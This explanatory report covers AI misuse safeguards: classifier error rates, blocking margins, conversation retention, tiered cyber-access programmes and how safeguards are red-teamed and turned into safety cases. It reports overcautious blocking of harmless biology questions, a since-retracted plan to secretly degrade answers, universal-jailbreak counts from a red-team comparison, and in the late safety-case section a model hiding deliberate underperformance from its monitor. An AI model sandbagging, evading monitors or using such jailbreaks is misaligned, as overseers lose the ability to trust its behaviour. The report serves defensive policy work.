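A second stage can reduce false flags by rechecking only the flagged requests. If it keeps 95% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones, about 9 dangerous requests and 100 harmless ones remain flagged each day, so roughly one in 12 flags is correct. However, the developer then misses about one more dangerous request every two days.

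This calculation holds only if the two stages make independent mistakes. But if one classifier wrongly flags a harmless question about a vaccine, another trained on the same examples may well flag it too. If the second stage kept 20% of the false flags instead of 1%, about 2,000 would remain. Developers can reduce these shared mistakes by using different kinds of checks. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on attempted jailbreaks, the scores of a probe and a classifier agreed less than those of two classifiers, even though the probe and classifier had learned from the same kind of data. Combining the probe with the classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers did.

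The 95% is an average over many attacks, so a given attacker may fail less often. Someone who finds a working jailbreak can reuse it until the developer notices.

The number of false alarms a developer can accept depends on what happens after each one. If a weaker model answers the flagged requests, 10,000 false alarms a day are an annoyance affecting one request in a thousand. If a person spends ten minutes reading each flagged conversation, reviewing those 10,000 takes almost 1,700 hours a day, whereas reviewing the 109 flags left after the second stage takes about 18. If the developer closes an account after each flag, even 100 false alarms a day would be too many. A developer therefore needs more evidence to start an investigation than to block a request, and still more to close an account.

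### How wide to draw the blocked area

A developer also has to decide what the classifier should treat as dangerous. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless. This "safety margin" makes the classifier more likely to stop everything harmful. It also limits the damage from a weak jailbreak, which may unblock only requests within the margin. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model because Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5 with stricter safeguards.

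The comparison of costs and harms used to choose a protection level also applies to blocking requests. In the base-rate example, blocking all the flagged requests is worthwhile if stopping one dangerous request prevents more than about 1,050 times as much harm as wrongly blocking a harmless one causes. That is plausible for a request that could help someone cause an epidemic. It is much less plausible for a request to find a common flaw in a small program, especially if free tools can find it too. A fallback model reduces the harm of wrongly blocking a request, which justifies a wider margin.

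Soon after releasing Fable 5, Anthropic had to block more kinds of requests. Researchers at Amazon had got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same and regarded the work as routine defence, but the US government had put export controls on the model after learning of the findings. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the researchers' technique in more than 99% of cases, accepting more false alarms during ordinary programming. Two months later, it allowed Fable 5.1 to look for software flaws but not to write attacks that exploit them.

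Biology safeguards developed similarly. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company started with a very broad classifier because refining it first would have delayed the model by weeks or months. It then rewrote the rules to describe permitted uses in detail, with advice from internal and external experts. Starting broad resembles the biosafety practice of beginning with strict containment. This approach works only if the developer keeps refining the rules after release, when it can already sell the model without doing so.

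### What legitimate users lose

Fable 5's wide safety margin soon affected early users with ordinary biology queries. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to a weaker model, but got a normal answer soon afterwards. The immunologist Derya Unutmaz said that standard cancer terminology set off the safeguards, according to IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5*.

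SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic's early data showed no fallback in at least 95% of sessions. Fallbacks can still be frequent in a few professions. If most customers write office documents, a small group of biologists could trigger a fallback in nearly every session without pushing the overall share above 5%. Developers should therefore report false alarms by field as well as overall.

Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that in September the biology safeguards triggered 85% less often on harmless elementary biology and medical questions than at Fable 5's launch, but life sciences research and development still went to weaker models. Claude Code users could expect about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session, but authorized break-in tests, writing working attacks, and searching compiled programs for flaws still went to weaker models. Defenders do all three. For example, a working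 attack can show a sceptical manager that a flaw is serious, and a company that depends on another firm's software often has only the compiled version to search.

The further drop of about 55% in blocks with Fable 5.2 in November is also Anthropic's own figure. It can't be combined with the September figures to get a total, because the September cyber figure measured interventions per session in Claude Code, while the November figure also covered Anthropic's chat and office products.

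Blocks can also fall either because the classifier has become better at telling harmless requests from dangerous ones or because the developer has decided to allow more. Part of the September reduction came from the decision to let Fable 5.1 look for flaws. Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as before, which independent testers could check by trying to jailbreak the model. A developer that announces fewer blocks should distinguish between the two causes, because only a better classifier is a technical improvement.

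Too many blocks can also drive customers away. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between AI models, said in Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. If they move to a model with weaker safeguards, Claude's wide safety margin can't stop the few who are dangerous. Organizations doing beneficial security or biomedical work can instead apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

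Users also need to know when a safeguard has changed their answer. Anthropic initially planned to secretly make Fable 5's answers worse when someone seemed to be developing a competing AI model. Researchers objected that they could no longer trust their measurements of the model. The company apologized, and The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* quotes it as saying "We made the wrong tradeoff". Anthropic now tells users about such interventions. Secrecy does make it harder for an attacker to tell which attempts have failed. But in biology or security, an honest user might act on an answer without knowing that it is deliberately poor.

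### How long to keep conversations

Monitoring across conversations requires a record of them. Many companies had bought access to Claude under zero data retention, which meant Anthropic analysed requests and answers and then discarded them. From June 9, 2026, Anthropic required those companies to let it store their requests and answers if they wanted to use Fable 5. It kept them for up to 30 days, or up to two years if its systems flagged a violation. Anthropic said the change did not affect consumer accounts because it already stored their conversations.

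Some large customers refused these terms. Microsoft restricted internal use of Fable 5, according to The Decoder. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models because storing their proprietary data would break privacy frameworks and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The GDPR allows a firm to store personal data if it has a legal basis, but only for as long as necessary. Stored conversations can also leak, and a hospital or law firm would have to explain to its patients or clients why another company held their information.

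Anthropic replied in September with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which keeps the records in cloud storage that the customer controls and runs automated monitoring on them there. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains that alerts go to the customer and that nobody at Anthropic reads them. The customer therefore needs staff to handle them. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that more than 100 customers helped develop the system. OpenAI had introduced a similar policy in August, according to The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models*.

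TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic* reports that Anthropic defended continued monitoring by pointing to "substantial evidence" of misuse. Business accounts need some monitoring, since an employee can misuse one and a criminal can steal its login. The new system resolves the objection about who holds the data, but it weakens investigations in two ways. A customer may be slow to investigate its own staff, or reluctant to report what it finds. And if a group spreads its work over accounts at several companies, each company will see only part of it. Anthropic could reduce the second problem if customers agreed to share a few details of confirmed misuse, but not the conversations themselves.

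During the transition, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5.1 with no retention until the new system was ready. In November, that system was still in private testing with companies including Salesforce and Stripe. During those months, the classifiers could still block these customers' dangerous requests, but nobody could review the discarded conversations if a new jailbreak came to light. Anthropic may have judged that large, known companies posed little risk, which is reasonable for deliberate misuse by the companies themselves but less so for misuse through stolen accounts.

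The best storage period depends on how long a harmful project takes. Thirty days may cover most of a cyberattack, but someone trying to make a biological weapon could need many months, and much of the evidence would be gone before a pattern appeared. Keeping every conversation for a year would help investigators but put far more private information at risk. A developer could instead delete ordinary conversations after 30 days and keep only a short record of an account's ambiguous requests, such as their dates and subjects. Anthropic similarly keeps flagged conversations longer. But in the base-rate example, if a single classifier with a 0.1% error rate decided what to flag, more than 99.9% of the conversations kept for two years would belong to people who had done nothing wrong. A second check before the longer storage begins would prevent most of these people's conversations from being kept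 that long.

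## Opening access in stages to verified users

Safeguards for ordinary customers often block a hospital's security team along with criminals, because both may make the same requests. Staged access is meant to separate them by checking who is asking. A developer first gives a model, or its riskier functions, to a few verified users, then to more as evidence accumulates. This lets defenders repair flaws before attackers have an equally capable model, and lets the developer study how a limited group uses the model while mistakes are still easy to contain.

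The head start helps little if defenders don't finish their repairs in time. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other AI companies would have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. So far, defenders have found flaws much faster than they have repaired them. Between April and July, organizations in Project Glasswing used Mythos models to find at least 129,000 verified flaws, and Anthropic had found another 5,500 in open-source software by October, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports just over 9,300 patches released by then. If each patch repaired one flaw, defenders had repaired about 7% of the flaws found.

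These figures are rough because the partners' data come from only 33 organizations. Anthropic thinks the true number of flaws is at least five times higher, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). But Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in October that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

### Two routes to tiered access

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organizations that it had chosen. In a draft announcement accidentally made public that March, it had warned that models after Mythos would exploit flaws far faster than defenders could respond (Fortune, 2026). In June, it invited about 150 more organizations, which first had to meet its security requirements. It estimated that for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. A separate Cyber Verification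 Program (CVP) gave vetted professionals looser safeguards on the Opus and Sonnet models.

On October 6, Anthropic merged the two programmes. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers, all of which include Mythos 5.1 and the newest Opus and Sonnet models. Glasswing members moved to the least restricted tier. The table shows the main terms as of early December from *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic's guide for applicants.

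| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it opens | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether flaws are real | Authorized break-in tests, simulated attacks, writing working attacks | Authorized high-risk tests of critical systems, such as power grids and flight systems |
| Who can apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
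| Approved users | No default limit for organizations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Security the user must have | Multifactor login, access keys replaced weekly | Phishing-resistant login, company-controlled devices, limits on outbound connections, background checks | The same, plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

OpenAI began by verifying the identities of a broader group of users through Trusted Access for Cyber, which it launched in February 2026. On August 10 it divided the programme that followed, Daybreak, into two levels, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work, such as reviewing code and investigating incidents, and gives users general-purpose models without the usual cyber classifiers. Daybreak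 Red is for advanced research and authorized attacks, and adds models that OpenAI has trained specially for security.

On November 5, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to selected Red customers and opened the older GPT-5.6-Cyber to all Red customers, according to CNA. It planned to extend GPT-6 Cyber to the rest within weeks. OpenAI rates the new model as Critical in cybersecurity and the older one as High. Google's similar programme, Fairwind, gives vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber guardrails, according to Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*.

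### Who qualifies and what proof they give

A developer first has to decide who the programme is for. Anthropic chose organizations for Glasswing by how many people an attack on them would harm. This directs the model to where each repair protects the most people, but leaves out nearly every small organization. The CVP selects applicants by the kind of work they do, which admits far more of them but gives the developer many more claims to check.

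Useful proof is hard for an impostor to produce. Anthropic asks for sources it can check independently, such as a public registry or a certification directory, and the name on the evidence must match the applicant's. A LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. Applicants for Defense Access verify their identity and describe their security work. Applicants for Red Team Access must also show a record of such work, and those for Specialized Access must show that they are authorized to test critical systems and explain what work the tier below doesn't let them do. Anthropic reviews every Specialized application with the US government.

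Verification relies partly on applicants attesting that they have the required security controls. Anthropic's software can enforce an expiry date on an access key, but it can't show whether a company checked its employees' backgrounds. OpenAI also relies partly on legal attestations, along with identity checks, monitoring and limits on approved uses, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday*. Attestations don't stop a dishonest customer from joining, though they give the developer grounds to remove that customer later.

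### What each tier unlocks

Both companies have measured how much a user can do at different levels of access. They used different tests, so the results aren't comparable between companies.

| Test | Access | Completed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: planning and carrying out cyber operations in several stages, with Claude Opus 5.5 | Ordinary customer | 0 of 50 attempts |
| | Defense Access | 4 of 50 |
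| | Red Team Access | 34 of 50 |
| OpenAI: sensitive requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several flaws into an attack | GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary customer | 1.5% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| | GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| | GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 succeeded in 67.6% of attempts with no safeguards. Defense Access therefore prevented most of the attacks that the model could carry out, while Red Team Access prevented almost none. Anthropic still blocks Red Team users from deploying ransomware, damaging physical systems or testing high-risk safety systems. For everything else in that tier, it relies on approving the right people and noticing misuse. The 50 attempts covered only 10 challenges, so the four successes under Defense Access could all come from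 one challenge that the classifiers handle badly.

GPT-5.6-Cyber is a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI trained to refuse fewer requests. The gap between its 95.0% and Sol's 1.5% therefore mostly reflects fewer refusals rather than greater skill. Sol was better than GPT-5.6-Cyber at finding flaws and writing reports about them, which OpenAI attributed to GPT-5.6-Cyber's shorter and less detailed write-ups.

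Removing Sol's classifiers for Daybreak Blue raised its completion rate by only half a percentage point, because the model itself still refused. A developer that wants verified users to do more may therefore have to retrain the model as well as remove the classifiers. Blue isn't meant for this kind of request, so its 2.0% completion rate doesn't measure its usefulness for reviewing code or analysing malware.

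GPT-6 Cyber is more capable as well as less likely to refuse. On ExploitGym it turned 48.5% of the flaws it was given into working attacks, compared with 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026), it also outperformed Astra on most cyber tasks that Astra didn't refuse.

Vetting a user doesn't prevent the model from attacking a system the user didn't choose. OpenAI measured this risk by placing a tempting but forbidden target beside the permitted one. Without special safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber attacked the forbidden target in 0.07% of tests. The rate for GPT-5.6-Cyber was 5.51%, based on figures in Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?*. With the safety instructions OpenAI uses in deployment, GPT-6 Cyber never attacked the forbidden target.

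That is a large improvement on this test, but it may not carry over to other situations. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that OpenAI's training included a simulation of the Hugging Face incident. Astra, which GPT-6 Cyber is based on, did well in OpenAI's simulation but not in the AI Security Institute's test.

A developer can also share a model's results without giving users direct access. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user can steer the model. In Claude Security, a customer chooses code it owns, and Mythos scans it and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs. The customer can't ask Mythos to write an attack. The service suits an organization that needs its own software repaired, but not a tester who needs to find out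 how far an intruder could get.

### Security, records and changes of stage

A verified user's account is valuable to a thief. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers. Of those flaws, 588 were previously unknown. The search cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw, according to The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch. Someone with a stolen login could try the same thing until OpenAI noticed.

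Both companies are therefore requiring stronger logins. Since September 1, OpenAI has required everyone with an individual Daybreak account to use a hardware security key, a small device that won't work on a fake login page. Anthropic will require similar protection for Defense Access from December 15, when it will also stop accepting the access keys that let software use an account. Until then, users must replace these access keys at least every seven days, which limits how long a stolen one works.

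Access should also stay with the people who need it. In Anthropic's developer console, an administrator assigns each tier to a separate workspace, and every administrator counts towards the limit on users. If an organization exceeds the limit for its tier, all its workspaces lose access until it removes enough people.

By default, Anthropic stores CVP users' conversations and has people review automatic safety warnings. Amazon's cloud service Bedrock doesn't yet support such reviews, so most Bedrock customers can't join. However, organizations that are already exempt from storage for Fable or Mythos can use the CVP internally without Anthropic keeping their conversations.

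A programme also needs rules for widening or narrowing access. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that violates its policies. This allows a fast response, but the programme would be more predictable for users and outsiders if the developer also published its criteria for opening the next stage. Useful evidence would include confirmed misuse per account, the share of permitted work that safeguards still block, the time it takes to close a stolen account, and how many of the flaws found have been repaired.

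A clean record in a small programme is weak evidence about a large one. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers to eventually need access to the most advanced cyber tools. Suppose 1,000 accounts go three months without misuse. At 95% confidence, up to about 0.3% of such accounts could still be misused in a similar period, which would be about 300 accounts in a programme of 100,000. This estimate assumes that the developer detects all misuse and that later applicants are as trustworthy as the first.

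How widely a developer opens access also depends on what rival models can do. If attackers can download a model that does the same work, restricting that work mainly hurts defenders, so the developer has a good reason to give more people access. The developer has reason to start again with a small group when a new version can do something no available model can, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Cyber.

### Three applications to Anthropic's programme

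A municipal water utility should apply for Defense Access. NexPanama's *Anthropic lanza una ampliación del programa de verificación cibernética*, a Spanish version of Anthropic's announcement, lists municipal utilities and regional hospitals among the eligible organizations. An administrator submits one application with photo identification and the utility's legal name, address and registration number. The utility then describes its security work and attests to its login controls. Anthropic aims to answer within two days.

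The utility can then use Mythos to investigate a break-in, analyse malware or check whether a reported flaw is real. The cheaper Team plan gives every user the looser safeguards, including staff who do no security work, so the utility should consider a plan that lets it assign access by role. Running critical infrastructure doesn't by itself qualify the utility for Specialized Access. It can hire a firm with Red Team Access to attack its office network as a test. Testing the computers that control its pumps would probably require a firm with Specialized Access, because Anthropic blocks Red Team users from actions that could damage physical systems.

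An individual researcher with a record of finding flaws can also get Defense Access, but no higher tier. The researcher needs a paid plan, an original identity document and possibly a live photograph taken by phone. A public profile in the researcher's name on a bug bounty site, where companies pay people who report flaws, can speed up the review. Anthropic counts independent bug hunting as internal use, so it doesn't need separate approval.

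Defense Access lets the researcher confirm that a flaw is real, but Anthropic may block an attempt to build a full attack from it. Forming a company could help the researcher get Red Team Access. One form of proof that a testing firm can submit is recent public credit, in its own name, for finding a flaw, so the researcher could have the next discovery credited to the company and then apply. The company would still need the required security controls, and meeting the listed conditions doesn't guarantee approval.

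A penetration-testing firm, which breaks into clients' systems with their permission, should apply for Red Team Access. It can qualify with a testing accreditation, credit for a recent flaw, full membership of an international association of incident-response teams, or authority to assign official numbers to flaws. A smaller firm with none of these needs all of the following:

- business registration at least one year old
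- public information about its testing services
- at least two testers with certificates in offensive security
- a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months

A firm approved to use Mythos can at first use it only for security work on its own systems, and has to apply again for each service it sells. In an approved service, the firm's staff operate the model and review its results, and the client receives only a finished report or repair. The firm may not sell a product that lets clients query the model themselves. Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team Access in two weeks and on a service in about one week, but Red Team reviews are taking longer because of high demand. A firm that qualifies for Defense Access can use that while it waits.

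### Why a biologist's purpose is harder to verify

Anthropic announced a Life Sciences Verification Program alongside Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. An applicant's account reposted on bubbles.town describes it and the CVP as the two ways vetted people and organizations can get a model with looser safeguards. Approval for one program doesn't carry over to the other. A security team in the CVP still has Anthropic's ordinary biology safeguards, even though Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* cites the model's abilities in both cybersecurity and biology as the reason for restricting it. OpenAI announced a special access programme for life-science research alongside GPT-5 in August 2025. The programme offered vetted customers in fields such as biodefence a less restricted version of the model.

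The owner of a computer network can prove its ownership, then give a tester written permission to attack particular machines. A developer can compare the model's actions with that permission and stop the model when it goes beyond what the permission allows. If the test goes wrong, the organization that agreed to it usually bears most of the harm.

Nobody owns a virus species or can consent to an epidemic on behalf of the people who would catch it. A biologist who asks how a mutation helps a virus evade immunity may be designing a vaccine or a weapon, and the developer can't tell which by checking a public register. Employment at a respected institute shows that the biologist has a plausible reason to ask, but not what they intend. The scientist whom the FBI blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters, for example, had a legitimate job. The developer also can't see the laboratory work, which may happen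 months after the conversation.

Checking permission has limits in computer security too. An attack that works on the tester's own copy of a program may also work on everyone else's, so permission to test one network doesn't show what the tester will do with the attack afterwards. Computer security's advantage over biology is therefore larger for testing a network than for research on widely used software.

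A life-science programme can partly offset the difficulty by approving projects instead of people. Applicants could name the organism and the planned experiments and provide approval from their institution's biosafety committee. The developer could then open only the subjects that the project needs. This would exclude some independent researchers and require scientists to explain changes of direction that are normal in research, but it would give the developer a definite plan to check each biologist's questions against.

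### The Mythos Preview breach and users' complaints

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to organizations it had vetted, but unauthorized people used a contractor's access to reach the model. The breach shows that vetting a partner does little to protect a model if a supplier with its own access has weaker controls. Anthropic's current rules address part of this problem by requiring outside testing firms to apply to the programme themselves, rather than being added to a client's account, and by requiring company-controlled devices at higher tiers. The developer's own contractors need equally strict controls, since their access may not come through the programme.

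Some defenders say their tier is too restricted. According to The Vanguard USA, security researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. About 100 researchers made a similar argument in an open letter after the US government restricted Fable 5 in June. The argument is weaker for attacks that only the newest restricted models can produce.

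OpenAI has responded by widening access in steps. It said in November that it was letting more organizations and individual researchers test Astra for defensive work through Daybreak Blue. Alex Goller of the security company Illumio told Infosecurity Magazine that Blue closed a gap that had left Hugging Face's staff unable to use frontier models while they responded to the July attack. Even a two-day review may be too slow once intruders are inside, so defenders should get approval before they need it. Anthropic warns approved users that its safeguards may still block some permitted work while it refines them.

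Small organizations object that the programmes favour large ones. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organizations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. By August, OpenAI's partners, including CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks, could build its cyber models into products they sell. A competitor without access may lose customers even if the rest of its product is better. OpenAI and Anthropic also sell security tools, so they have a commercial interest in deciding who gets their best models.

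Anthropic replies that it expects many companies doing defensive work to qualify for Defense Access. It also offers free scans to open-source projects and has set aside $35 million in credits for groups that help secure that software. In October it started a programme that provides models, on-site engineers and threat research to organizations that run power, water and transport systems. OpenAI has announced a $1 billion initiative for people who protect critical infrastructure. This help may do more for a small utility than direct access to a model, because the utility may have nobody to operate the model or fix the flaws it finds. It doesn't resolve the complaint from small security companies that compete with the chosen partners.

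A foreign organization's legal environment can count against its application, and better evidence won't change that. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* guide said the company considers an applicant's legal environment and whether someone could divert the model's abilities or compel the applicant to share access. The company was also more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. A refused applicant can reapply after seven days, but a foreign hospital, for example, would still be subject to its country's laws.

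The partners Anthropic added in June came from more than 15 countries, and *Anthropic Boosts Project Glasswing To 150 Organizations In 15 Countries* (2026) names Samsung, SK Telecom, NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency among them. The company says it is working with the US government to make more organizations in the United States and abroad eligible for Specialized Access. Foreign users also benefit when partners repair widely used software. They gain much less if they rely on locally written programs that no approved partner uses, which is a reason to let national cybersecurity agencies request scans on their behalf.

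Customers also worry about what happens to their data. A conversation from a penetration test may show how to get into the customer's network, so leaking it could do more damage than leaking ordinary office work. Anthropic plans to offer eligible CVP users the same customer-controlled storage as its other business customers. OpenAI told Daybreak customers that they can still opt out of having their use of the programme train its models. An opt-out from training covers only training, so customers should also ask how long the developer keeps their conversations and who may read them.

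## Testing the safeguards and deciding to release, delay or withdraw

Refusals, classifiers and user checks reduce risk only if they withstand people trying to defeat them. Before releasing a model, a developer pays testers to attack its safeguards, fixes the weaknesses they find, and decides whether the safeguards are good enough to release the model. The developer has to keep testing after release, because customers and criminals will try things that the testers did not.

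### How a safeguard test works

Testing safeguards requires a claim specific enough to be proved false, such as that a person with no training in biology, $30,000 and six months could not get useful answers from the model to most of the questions involved in making a known weapon. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends starting with a requirement of this kind, which names the attackers and states any assumptions. The developer then lists its safeguards, gathers evidence about how well they work, plans regular reassessments, and explains in writing why the evidence and plans justify a release. The institute wants outsiders either to gather the evidence or to check it, and sees value in publishing the justification, with sensitive details removed if necessary.

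The test team needs at least as much time, money, skill and information as the attacker. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer could arrange this. The developer hires contractors with a record of defeating safeguards and also pays members of the public for successful attacks. Testers may attempt the dangerous requests in any order, use other AI models, and buy jailbreaks on black markets. Contractors earn a bonus for success and own no shares in the company, since shareholders might want the model released. These details matter because a lazy or underfunded team can make a weak safeguard look strong by failing to break it.

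After the test, the developer fixes the weaknesses and tests again. The second test needs new attacks, because a classifier trained on the first set may have learned to block only those attacks.

The developer also needs to respond quickly after release. In the example by Clymer and colleagues, the developer updates the safeguards every 24 hours to counter newly discovered jailbreaks, pays people who report jailbreaks, and buys any that are on sale at a price a novice might pay. The testers keep working while the model is available. Clymer and colleagues also suggest rehearsing the response before release, so that staff already know who can restrict the model in an emergency.

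### FAR.AI's comparison of four models

In July 2026 the research organization FAR.AI published *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), which compared safeguards at four companies. The researchers tested 1,000 attacks that software had assembled at random from known techniques and 500 that an experienced tester had put together. The dangerous requests covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats.

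To save money, the team first tried each attack on eight requests in a field. If it worked on at least half, they tried it on 24 more, and if it again worked on at least half, they tried it on the full set of 72. They counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in any one field.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | From 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
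|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The differences are far too large to be due to chance. They limit what one careful company can achieve, because someone Claude refuses can try Grok. Timm and colleagues argue that the weaker companies could have prevented these failures with defences their competitors had already described publicly.

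None of the 1,500 attacks worked against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but this doesn't prove that no universal jailbreak exists. After 1,000 random attacks with no successes, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, about 300,000 of the more than 100 million possible combinations of techniques could work. The 500 failed expert-guided attacks are stronger evidence, because expert guidance raised the success rate more than tenfold against the two weaker models. But all the attacks were fixed in advance. The team didn't test attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which it expects to work better against well-defended models and to cost much more.

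When people checked a sample of 600 responses, they found that the automatic graders had also missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks, and a third of those in biology. At that rate, a biology jailbreak that worked every time would score only about 67%, below the 75% threshold. Random search found no universal biology jailbreak in any of the four models, perhaps partly because of the graders' misses. But the graders can't have missed a third of the successes for every attack, because ten expert-guided attacks passed the threshold in biology against an older model, Grok 4.3.

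Timm and colleagues estimate that if a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or Sol exists, an attacker using the team's tools would probably have to spend at least $14,200 to find one in a given field. The real cost could be far higher, but this minimum is within the $30,000 that Clymer and colleagues allow a novice attacker. The comparison therefore shows that these two models are much harder to break than the others, but not that they would stop a novice with that budget. It also doesn't show how much harm a successful attacker could do, because the team did not check whether the answers were accurate and tested the models only in conversation, without giving them tools.

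### From attacker effort to expected harm

A developer can't decide whether to release a model just by counting jailbreaks. Clymer and colleagues convert test results into expected harm by asking how much time the safeguards add to an attack and how many attackers would give up as a result. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains that this is useful because, if a developer can say which test result corresponds to an acceptable risk, it can set a threshold beforehand and others can check whether it kept to it.

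The argument follows one kind of attacker, a novice working alone who spends more than two weeks on the attempt. Experts estimate the number of attempts a year (*a*), the damage from a successful one (*D*), and how long attackers persist before giving up. If *f*(*t*) describes how attackers' total effort is spread over different lengths of time, and *p*(*t*) is the chance that an attacker who has spent time *t* succeeds, the expected damage per year is

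*a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*.

Safeguards change *p*. The testers measure *E*, the extra time needed to get past the safeguards for all the requests that an attacker would otherwise have made by time *t*. If *p*₀ is the chance of success with an unprotected model and *p*₁ the chance with safeguards, then

*p*₁(*t* + *E*) = *p*₀(*t*).

The attacker reaches the same chance of success, but later. The developer calculates the expected damage with the protected model, subtracts the damage expected if the model did not exist, and compares the difference with its limit.

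As an invented example, suppose 20 novices attempt an attack each year. With an unprotected model, those who keep going for 100 days have a 10% chance of success, and those who stop sooner have none. If eight of them last 100 days, the expected number of successes is 0.8 a year. If safeguards add 60 days and only two people last the full 160, the expected number falls to 0.2. If the expected number without the model is 0.05, releasing the protected model adds 0.15 expected successful attacks a year, while releasing it unprotected would add 0.75.

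Clymer and colleagues combine this estimate with three policies. The developer releases a model only if the estimated risk is below the limit, keeps testing after release, and corrects any rise in risk before it passes the limit, cutting off access if necessary. The complete argument, with its evidence, is called a safety case. It is more useful than a collection of test scores because critics can see which evidence each claim depends on.

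### The weakest assumptions in the safety case

The result depends heavily on how long attackers persist, which nobody has measured for people trying to make weapons. With the same safeguards and test results, if six of the 20 novices in the example persisted for 160 days instead of two, releasing the protected model would add 0.55 successes a year, almost four times as many as in the original example.

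The calculation also treats attempts as independent, but a published jailbreak would remove the extra 60 days for everyone at once. It assumes a fixed number of attempts, although a model known to be helpful might encourage more people to try. The argument also covers only novices. Anthropic has said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, so a developer of such a model would need a separate argument about those attackers.

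Clymer and colleagues examine the sudden failure of all safeguards. In their simulation, the risk passes the limit three months after a universal jailbreak appears, so a developer that reacts within one month is in time. But the three months depend on example settings and assume a slow kind of attack. An attacker who needs only a few answers, or can do serious damage within days, would finish before the developer had responded. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't suit such threats. It is therefore easier to apply to the long work of making a biological weapon than to many cyberattacks.

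The safety case also assumes that a model behaves in tests as it will in use, but this premise has become weaker since 2025. It relied partly on models seeming unable to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety tests. In 2026, Astra hid deliberate underperformance from OpenAI's monitor when testers told it to. A developer can therefore no longer assume that models lack the skill to behave well in tests and then help attackers after release, though this result doesn't show that Astra would do so.

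Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a "toy model" with highly uncertain inputs, but still think it is better than having none. That seems right if developers use it to find out which assumptions would change their decision. A developer that presented a single result as the measured risk of its AI model would be claiming far more than the method can support.

### The US restrictions of June 2026

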